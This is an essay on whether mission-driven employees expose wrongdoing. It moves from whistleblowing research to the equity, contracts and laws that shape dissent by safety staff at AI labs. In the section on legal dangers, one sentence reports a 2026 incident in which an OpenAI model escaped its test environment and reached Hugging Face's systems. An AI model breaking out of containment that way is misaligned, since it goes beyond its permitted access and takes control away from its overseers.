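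In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed the board's 2010 survey, which 42,020 employees answered. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. The researchers compared 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who told nobody. They left out people who had told only friends, relatives or co-workers.

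They reduced the survey to fourteen factors and estimated how each was related to reporting with the others held constant. For some of these factors, the table shows how much the odds of reporting (the chance that someone reports divided by the chance that they don't) change with a one-point rise. Most of the scales have four or five points.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---|
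| Concern for others and for public service | +32% |
| Knowing which agencies handle reports | +16% |
| Believing that the organisation is fair | +13% |
| Caring about bonuses, promotion and other benefits | No clear effect |
| Fear of reprisal | No clear effect |
| Loyalty | −12% |
| Wanting anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | −17% |

Concern for others had the largest effect, but it was modest. About 57 percent of the people in the comparison reported what they saw. For someone with an average chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise that chance to about 64 percent, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54 percent.

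The loyalty score measured how much people would worry that a report might get someone in trouble, hurt the agency's reputation, sour relations with co-workers or make them look disloyal. It did not measure devotion to the agency. The statement closest to Moskos's idea of an institution, "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", belonged to the other score. Employees who agreed with it also tended to say that public service mattered to them and that they would stand up for other people's rights. Dungan and colleagues acknowledged that the statement is ambiguous, but these answers suggest that devotion to the agency and a willingness to expose its faults often go together, and that worry about the consequences for colleagues is what holds people back.

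The effect of loyalty was also no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, while the effect of concern for others remained. Another problem is that the employees answered after they had decided whether to report. Someone who has taken a risk to expose waste may afterwards think of himself as a person who puts society first.

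To deal with this, the same researchers asked 150 online workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty again had opposite effects, and the other twelve factors had no clear effect. But the workers only said what they would do. They also misjudged the causes, ranking concern for others ninth of the fourteen factors in importance and loyalty eleventh, well below fear of reprisal. Managers who share this belief may assume that frightened staff will stay quiet, and overlook those who would speak up anyway.

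The survey gives less support to the grid of motive and loyalty proposed earlier for safety staff, which predicts who will take a dispute outside the lab. Among the federal whistleblowers, 1,405 used only internal channels and 359 went outside, including 272 who had also reported internally. Neither concern for others nor loyalty clearly predicted which route people took. Employees were more likely to use only internal channels if they thought the organisation was fair and if it had taught them how to report wrongdoing. Going outside may therefore depend more on how an employer handles complaints than on the character of the person complaining. However, the survey is an imperfect test of public dissent because "outside" included union representatives and government watchdogs as well as the press.

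### Loyal to whom?

The survey can't establish that values cause people to report. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tried to change people's values for a few minutes to see whether this affected their willingness to report. They first asked 83 people how much they valued fairness over loyalty, and how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who favoured fairness over loyalty more strongly tended to say they were more likely to report (r = .28). Neither value predicted willingness to report by itself.

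In two further experiments, with 142 and 151 people, some participants wrote short essays arguing that justice matters more than loyalty, and others argued the reverse. Those who argued for justice were more willing to report offenders, by 0.47 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.36 in the other. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a relative or close friend and almost none when the offender was a stranger.

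In another experiment, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among workers on their platform, then saw a sloppily typed task that a previous worker had supposedly submitted. The researchers asked whether that worker had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Those who had written about fairness judged the worker more harshly, by 0.37 of a standard deviation, though it takes little courage to report an anonymous stranger for poor work. None of these experiments had a group that wrote about something neutral, so they can't show whether thinking about fairness encourages reporting or thinking about loyalty discourages it.

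People's memories of real decisions fit the same pattern. Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to describe a time when they knew of someone's wrongdoing and could have reported it. Independent readers found fairness among the reasons of 72 percent of those who had reported and 5 percent of those who had not. They found loyalty among the reasons of 23 percent of those who had reported and 49 percent of those who had not.

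The same paper suggests a way to reconcile loyalty with dissent. A person can be loyal to a friend, an employer or society as a whole, and the philosopher Richard Rorty described justice as a "larger loyalty". A report usually helps a broad group, such as the public, at the expense of a narrow one, such as a team. In three studies with 929 people, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that thinking about this dilemma in abstract terms made people more likely to report, particularly when loyalty was on their minds. A safety researcher who thinks about "the company" and "the public" may therefore be more likely to report than one who pictures the manager in the next office.

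### What people say and what they do

Much of this research measures intentions, which can differ greatly from behaviour. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Piero Bocchiaro and two colleagues asked 149 students in Amsterdam to recommend a distressing experiment to other students, and gave them a way to report it to an ethics committee. Only 9.4 percent reported it. In a separate group who only heard the situation described, about 65 percent said they would have.

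Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting. One likely reason is that people's answers about their values and about whether they would speak up are both influenced by how they like to see themselves.

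The federal survey shows how stated willingness to report wrongdoing can mislead. Employees who cared more about bonuses and promotion said they were more likely to report it, and employees who feared reprisal said they were less likely to. Neither factor was related to whether people had actually reported anything. Concern for others was related to both stated willingness and actual reporting.

Intentions still have some value, though. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that scholars had repeated doubts about them for years without gathering much evidence. But a survey asking AI lab employees whether they would resign over an unsafe launch would probably exaggerate the difference between mission-driven staff and everyone else.

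### The zookeepers

A sense of calling can also make people put up with a lot. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed 23 American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos, receiving 982 replies. Keepers make a good test because little else explains why they do the job. Their average pay was $24,640 a year, although 82 percent had college degrees, according to Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping*, a student summary of the research.

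Many keepers felt that they were born for the work. The two researchers compared this with the Protestant reformers' idea of a calling as a duty to use the gifts one has been given, and contrasted it with the modern idea of a calling as fulfilling work. Keepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work, but they also saw it as a moral duty and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

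An employer can take advantage of a worker's commitment. *The role of self-care in perceptions of satisfaction with life* (2025), a study of zoo and aquarium staff, notes that a calling was associated with lower income among the zookeepers. People with a calling may accept worse offers, or managers may make worse offers to people they know won't leave, as the employer of a committed worker does in Besley and Ghatak's model. *Meaningful Work, Well-Being, and Health* (2023) treats the zookeepers as the classic example of how meaningful work can lead to exploitation.

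In *Do you have what it takes to find a professional calling?* (2011), Thompson recalled that most zookeepers, when asked what would make them leave, said that nothing would. The researchers then asked what they would do if the zoo neglected or mistreated its animals, and the keepers typically said they would still not leave.

Keepers who refuse to leave can still speak up, and quitting a cruel zoo would mean leaving the animals behind. The survey also found that keepers with a calling held their zoo to a higher standard, which seems more likely to lead to complaints than to obedience. The study clearly shows that people with a calling accept harm to themselves, but it offers much less evidence that they accept harm to what they are called to protect.

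Safety researchers at frontier labs are very well paid, so they are hardly exploited in the way the keepers are. But like the keepers, they have a reason to stay that gets stronger when conditions get worse. A researcher who thinks her lab is becoming reckless may feel that her work on its models is needed more than ever.

### Harm done for the employer's benefit

Attachment to the employer itself is more worrying. *Examining the Pro-Self and Prosocial Components of a Calling Outlook* (2023), a review of research on callings, reports that people with this sense of duty tend to identify with their organisation and are less inclined to leave it. People who identify with an organisation feel its successes and failures as their own.

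In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would, for example, exaggerate the truth to make their company look good or withhold damaging information about its products from customers. Employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. These employees seemed to be repaying the company for treating them well, or expecting it to repay them.

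Softening a report on what a model can do would be this kind of act. A grateful employee of a generous lab might do it without any thought of a bonus. But the survey asked about willingness, which may not predict behavior, and a sense of duty may have the opposite effect. *Forms of Calling and Helping Behaviors at Work* (2024) predicted that people with a calling would feel a stronger moral duty, which would make them less willing to act unethically for their employer. Compared with a researcher devoted to the company, one whose calling is to reduce the risks of AI has an additional reason to keep the report accurate.

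### Officers who disagreed with a war

Armed forces offer the closest comparison, because senior officers have usually given their working lives to the institution and know much about what it is doing wrong. During the escalation in Vietnam, most senior American officers kept their objections within the government. The historian and Army officer H. R. McMaster argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, doubted that President Johnson's gradual approach could succeed, but did not confront him effectively or tell Congress plainly. McMaster blamed deference, but also each chief's loyalty to his own service. The chiefs wanted to protect their services' interests, and this interfered with their duty to the military as a whole.

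Harold K. Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, thought that the president's refusal to call up the reserves in 1965 was a grave mistake. Late in life, he is said to have told a story about setting out for the White House to resign, then turning back because he decided he could do more good by staying. His reasoning was the trap that Hirschman described, and he came to regard his decision as a failure of moral courage only when it was too late. It is impossible to know whether resigning would have changed anything, since the president could have appointed someone else.

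In the spring of 2006, half a dozen retired generals publicly called for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to go, mostly over his handling of the war in Iraq. John Batiste had commanded a division there and had turned down a promotion before retiring. Gregory Newbold had been director of operations for the Joint Staff and retired a few months before the invasion, partly because he opposed it. In *Time* magazine, he regretted not challenging the plans more openly while he was in uniform. These men had spent decades in the institution and spoke as its defenders, but they did so in public only after they had left. Newbold spoke out more than three years after the decision he thought wrong.

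Their critics thought even this was too much. Political scientist Peter Feaver has argued that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong", and that officers should give frank advice in private and then carry out the decision. If generals resigned in protest whenever a president rejected their advice, they would have a kind of veto, and presidents would start choosing docile generals. By contrast, Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, argued in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that officers have moral responsibilities of their own, and must refuse an order likely to do serious harm to the nation, the military or their subordinates when its benefits do not clearly outweigh that harm.

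Feaver's main argument does not apply to AI companies. Officers defer to politicians because voters elected those politicians, but nobody elected the chief executive of a frontier lab, so a safety researcher who resigns in protest does not override a public decision. The argument about docility applies better. A company that expects its safety staff to denounce it may hire less independent people or show its staff less, and the public might then learn less about its models.

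### Can money make a whistleblower?

If conviction doesn't reliably lead people to speak up, a reward might. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

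Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, ordinary staff may find fraudulent bills easier to spot than false accounts. Still, the gap is large, and it reflects what people did rather than what they said they would do. Evidently some pay-driven employees, and not only mission-driven ones, will speak up if they are paid to.

That can be reconciled with the federal survey, where caring about bonuses and promotion did not predict reporting. The survey measured how much people valued what their employer could give them, and an employer does not want to reward staff for exposing a scandal. It did not measure how they would respond to a large payment from someone else, such as a reward under the Act, which comes out of the money recovered.

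Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared rewards with other legal measures in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They described illegal conduct at a company to more than 2,000 employees and varied what the law offered or demanded, such as a payment, protection from retaliation, a duty to report or a fine for keeping quiet. Money increased people's willingness to report most when they did not find the conduct very offensive. When they found it very offensive, a reward added little, and a small one could make them less willing to report than no reward. Similarly, the Israeli students collected less for charity when promised a small commission.

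The two studies suggest that rewards mainly persuade people who would not have reported wrongdoing out of conscience alone. That could be valuable at a lab where many employees are motivated by both mission and pay. But rewards work most easily when wrongdoing has produced money that can be recovered and shared. A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone produces no such money, and a safety researcher with several million dollars in shares would need a very large reward to come out ahead.

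### Serving the mission or betraying it

Whether committed people think their organisation is serving its mission explains much of the disagreement in this evidence. A zookeeper who accepts low pay believes the sacrifice helps the animals. A federal employee who reports waste believes someone is damaging the public service he or she joined to provide. Both may be equally devoted. Commitment gives people a reason to put up with hardship and defend the organisation to outsiders while they see it as serving its mission, but a reason to fight it once they see it as betraying that mission.

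This is an inference from studies of other questions. None of them measured whether people thought their organisation was faithful to its purpose and then tracked what they did. The cases of Harold Johnson and Newbold also show that thinking it has gone wrong is not enough to make someone speak up. Both thought their government was making a terrible mistake, but Johnson believed he could still do good from inside, and Newbold did not challenge it openly while he was in uniform. People also have to believe that speaking up is legitimate and has some chance of working.

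Employees may also struggle to recognise when a lab has betrayed its mission. A lab may give up on safety gradually, shortening one round of testing and then another with a plausible reason each time, and it is unlikely to announce the change. Committed employees may take longer than detached colleagues to conclude that the mission is gone, because they would also have to conclude that they had spent years helping the wrong side. To guard against this, safety researchers could list, when they join, the decisions that would convince them the lab had abandoned its mission, and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

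## What does it cost to dissent at an AI lab?

A researcher who concludes that her lab has betrayed its mission still has to decide whether to risk saying so. She may lose her job, her shares and her reputation with other employers. How much she stands to lose depends largely on contracts and laws, which apply to all staff regardless of how much they care about the mission.

### How shares tie people to a lab

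Shares granted to lab employees vest in instalments, and anyone who leaves gives up the unvested shares. A typical grant in the technology industry vests over four years, with nothing in the first twelve months. The former researcher Jacob Coxon told Axios that the initial wait at Anthropic is six months.

Suppose a researcher is granted $1.6 million of shares that vest monthly over four years, with the first six months' shares vesting together at the end of month six. If she leaves after five months, she gets nothing. At six months she gets $200,000 of shares, and each later month adds about $33,000. A rising share price makes leaving more expensive. If the price goes up eightfold, as Anthropic's roughly did before its public share sale, each further month brings her about $267,000.

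Vesting discourages people from resigning, and from doing anything that might get them fired. A lab can also have financial power over former employees. They own their vested shares, but shares in a private company are hard to sell, and they may have to wait years for a tender offer, a share sale that the company organises and whose terms it controls. Until then, a former employee can own valuable shares but be unable to pay a lawyer, and can depend on the lab for permission to sell.

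A stock-market listing ends this dependence because owners can sell their shares to anyone through the exchange, though staff usually have to wait a few months first. Once someone has left and sold their shares, they have none for the company to threaten.

After a listing, an employee who knows of a hidden danger and sells her shares before revealing it may also be guilty of insider trading, so she may have to speak while she still owns them and accept the fall in price. But American law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. A researcher who thinks her lab has misled investors about safety may therefore be better protected after a listing.

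### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI went further than vesting and put shares that employees already owned at risk. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed an agreement that barred departing employees who signed it from ever criticising OpenAI or telling anyone that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

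Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He then refused to give up his freedom to speak, though he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His choice shows his motive unusually clearly, because he expected nothing in return for the money except that freedom.

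Five days after publishing Piper's article, the news site Vox described the documents in more detail. Employees had to sign within 60 days of leaving to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and the company resisted when the employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. In exchange for signing, they received only the equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

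One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them. The founding documents of OpenAI's holding company gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it cancel the vested equity of anyone it fired, so an employee whose shares had vested could still lose them if she was fired for dissenting.

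Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had existed since 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox obtained founding documents signed by Altman, dated April 2023, and a termination letter signed by Kwon that included the 60-day condition, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

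OpenAI soon gave way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was freeing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and had promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It kept the agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Vox noted that OpenAI had still not promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. The next month, the company said that current and former employees could sell their shares on equal terms. Kokotajlo's refusal seems to have cost him nothing in the end, although he could not have known that at the time.

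Most of the former employees who faced this choice signed, according to Vox, but that doesn't show they cared more about money than about safety. Some may have had nothing critical to say, and others may have signed because they had only seven days to decide and no lawyer. Most of the people OpenAI released from the agreement also made no immediate public comment, so either they had little to add or something other than their shares was keeping them quiet.

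In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. The Commission forbids companies, including private ones, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it. It also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Waiving rewards would remove the kind of incentive that may explain why employees exposed so many health care frauds. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

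### What other labs asked their staff to sign

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the online forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had begun removing the terms in June, and that it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Someone who accepts severance pay in return for silence gets something extra, unlike the people who signed OpenAI's agreement, but the public loses the same information in both cases.

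Google kept a lifetime non-disparagement clause for longer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who did not work on safety, resigned in October 2026 over Google's dealings with the Israeli and American governments. She then criticised the company despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". An employee can estimate the cost of losing a job much more easily than the cost of being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies.

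Other DeepMind researchers had asked their managers to remove the clause. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November that Google had begun to leave it out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. The company said it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and an executive told its British staff the same. This is weaker than deleting the clause, because a future executive could change the policy. The clause may not be enforceable, but one employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) thought that in that case its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause could well have that effect, since even a one percent chance of a ruinous lawsuit would worry most people.

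A lab can punish current staff by firing them, without needing a special clause. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so is not a neutral observer, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. But the dismissals may make the researchers' former colleagues more cautious about talking to outsiders even if they don't know who is right.

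### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has protected some whistleblowers at AI labs since January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports that a lab has broken SB 53 itself, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

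Many safety staff should qualify for California's AI whistleblower protections, but the boundary is unclear. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies. A researcher who studies models' internal workings might not, and a product engineer who happens to discover a danger probably doesn't. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

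The danger also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

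Covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text that FindLaw publishes. The list does not include journalists or the general public. A lab may not retaliate against an employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. An employee who sues can ask a court to stop the retaliation and can recover legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the lab's action against her, the lab must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for its narrow coverage and incomplete remedies.

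The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that it would cover independent contractors and former employees as well as current ones. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and sue in federal court if the department did not act. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies, and no contract could waive these rights. For a researcher who earns more in shares than in salary, the value of double back pay would depend heavily on whether a court counted lost shares as pay.

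Congress has not passed the bill, which went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals, and there have been no reports since then that they passed. Congress might even weaken the existing protection. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, which could include the whistleblower section of SB 53, depending on the final wording.

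The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, who can report directly to a public authority. If a company dismisses them, it has to prove that the dismissal was not retaliation. They can also go to the press, but normally only if the authorities have failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or reporting to the authorities would be futile or risk retaliation. The EU's AI Office has an online channel for anonymous tips. A researcher in San Francisco could use it, but European law could do little to protect her job.

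DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British whistleblower law covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent such a report. It protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

### When the danger is legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. A safety researcher may worry that her lab is about to do something reckless but legal. For this reason, employees who signed an open letter in 2024 said that ordinary protections were not enough.

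Sayidali and colleagues illustrated the gap in legal protection with an incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Her warning would fit the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger well, but that standard applies only to government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

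SB 53 closes part of the gap, but its threshold leaves out many serious concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for an unrelated reason, sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she was right about both the product and the firing, harm to children one at a time would not meet the law's threshold of more than 50 victims in a single incident.

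What counts as a violation of SB 53 also depends partly on what the lab has promised, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that her lab cut testing before a launch from six weeks to one is reporting a violation if the lab promised six weeks, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing. Precise promises therefore give staff more protection, and a lab that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to be vague. The EU's AI Act depends less on the lab's wording, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, although employees and regulators may disagree about how much testing is enough.

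The federal bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if no one had broken a law. A lab could object that AI researchers constantly disagree about what is dangerous, and that such a broad standard would encourage them to disclose trade secrets whenever they lost an argument. This worry is reasonable for disclosures to the press but much weaker for confidential reports to a government agency, and courts have applied the same standard to federal employees for decades.

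### Reporting inside the lab

Employees can also report a danger internally. When the open letter appeared, OpenAI pointed to its question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Later in 2024 the company published a policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. The same year, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules it follows for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

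According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, a large AI developer must let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously within the company. It must also give an employee who reports monthly updates on its investigation, and tell its officers and directors about such reports at least once a quarter.

These channels could matter a lot, since federal employees who thought their agency was fair and knew how to report wrongdoing were more likely to keep their complaints internal. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result, a manager who receives an anonymous complaint about it has few people to suspect. Quarterly reports to directors may also come too late, because a lab can test and release a model in much less than three months.

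### When speaking is worth the cost

A simple rule combines the costs with the reasons for speaking. A person should speak if

$$pV + C > L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and $V$ is how much the person values that change. $C$ is how much they value acting on conscience whatever happens, and $L$ is the expected loss of job, shares and standing. Measuring conscience in dollars is artificial, but $C$ can be read as the most someone would pay to avoid having kept quiet.

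Eva, an invented safety researcher, thinks that her lab's next launch is unsafe and is considering a public warning. All the figures are invented too:

- She would give $2 million to stop the launch and thinks a warning has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, so $pV$ is $100,000.
- She would pay $150,000 to avoid having kept quiet, which brings her total reason for speaking to $250,000.
- She expects a 60 percent chance that the lab will fire her, which would cost her $200,000 in lost pay.
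- She expects damage to her standing that she values at $50,000, whether or not she keeps her job.
- A first instalment of shares worth $400,000 vests in one month, and she would lose it if the lab fired her before then.

Before vesting, her expected loss is $410,000 (60 percent of $600,000, plus $50,000). After vesting, she can no longer lose the shares, so her expected loss falls to $170,000 (60 percent of $200,000, plus $50,000).

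| Eva's situation | Reason to speak | Expected loss | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month before the shares vest | $250,000 | $410,000 | Stays silent |
| Just after they vest, with the launch still ahead | $250,000 | $170,000 | Speaks |
| Just after they vest, but the lab has a 50 percent chance of cancelling them if she speaks | $250,000 | $370,000 | Stays silent |
| Just after they vest, but the launch has already happened | $150,000 | $170,000 | Stays silent |

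Eva's values are the same in every row. The third row resembles OpenAI's old agreements, under which vested shares could restrain an employee almost as much as unvested ones. In the last row, she has waited a month to protect her shares, and by then she can no longer stop the launch. Her conscience alone doesn't quite outweigh what she would still lose by speaking up, so she never does, though she had meant to wait only a short time.

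Suppose two of Eva's colleagues have the same shares. Frank hardly cares about the launch, and his reasons for speaking total $20,000. Grace cares twice as much as Eva, at $500,000, but losing her job would force her to leave the country, which she counts as a loss of $1 million. A month before vesting, all three are silent, and an observer who took silence as a sign of being driven by pay would be right only about Frank. After vesting, Eva speaks, but Grace stays silent because her expected loss is $650,000. The observer can't tell her from Frank, even though she cares the most of the three and he cares the least.

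Speaking isn't proof of conviction either. If a publisher offered Frank $300,000 for a book about the lab, he would speak as soon as his shares had vested. People who resign in protest after their shares vest may care as much as those who leave with nothing, though they have given less evidence of it.

The rule may overstate how carefully people calculate. Among federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, fear of reprisal had no clear effect on whether they reported it. Some people probably see speaking up as a duty and do it without weighing what they could lose. But those employees had legal protection and did not stand to lose millions in shares. At OpenAI, where the sums were enormous, most people signed.

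Anthropic's staff may soon provide a better test. Many of them will become free to sell most of their shares in spring 2027, and those who sell will have less money to lose by speaking out, while their values presumably stay much the same. A sharp rise in public criticism from current and former employees would suggest that money had been keeping some of them quiet. If criticism doesn't rise, they may have little to criticise, or they may fear losing their jobs and their colleagues' respect more than they feared losing money.

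## What have lab staff done when they disagreed with their employer?

The largest revolt by lab employees so far was in support of their chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter in which they warned that they might follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including safety staff.

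They all still worked at OpenAI, but their threat was less risky than it sounds because Microsoft had offered to hire them and match their pay. Doing nothing could have cost them more, since employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might well have collapsed if Altman had not returned. He was back within days, three of the four directors who had fired him left the board, and the share sale went ahead.

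The signatories also appealed to the mission. They complained that the board had told the company's leaders that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The remark was tactless, but it was a defensible reading of the directors' job, because OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, not to investors.

Loyalty to the company and the value of their shares both gave staff reason to sign, so it is impossible to tell from the letter which motive moved them. Nearly everyone signed, so we can also learn almost nothing about a person from their signature. Their method is easier to classify, because Moskos expected workers in an occupation to act together in public and threaten to take their skills elsewhere. These workers, however, did so in the name of a mission and a leader they trusted.

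### Letters across the labs

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was much smaller. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked the labs to give up agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks.

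Eight of the thirteen signatories had already left the lab they were writing about. Of the other five, four worked at OpenAI and withheld their names. The fifth, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave his name but said he had no particular complaint about his employer. So nobody criticised a current employer under their own name. All seven named signatories had worked on AI safety or governance. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises of silence less than two weeks earlier, which made it safer for them to sign.

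Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic promised their staff anonymous ways to raise concerns, and California has since passed its whistleblower protections. The letter may have helped, but the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements had already put the labs under pressure.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit gave up control of the business. Most had worked on safety or policy, and they no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the brief was probably a minor influence.

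Four of the twelve, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter, so counting the 25 signatures on the two documents overstates how many people spoke out.

Current employees were more willing to sign a letter about another company's dispute. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that staff at Google and OpenAI had called for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The letter was not specifically a protest by safety staff. The signatories presumably had jobs and unvested shares to lose, and they were urging their employers to turn down revenue.

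They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if employees didn't know where the others stood. The same problem exists inside a single company. Suppose 300 people would each sign a protest if at least 100 colleagues had already signed. Nobody signs first, so they all look content to their manager. An organiser who collects names privately and publishes them together can get all 300. A letter therefore requires much less sacrifice than a resignation, though it may not work. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

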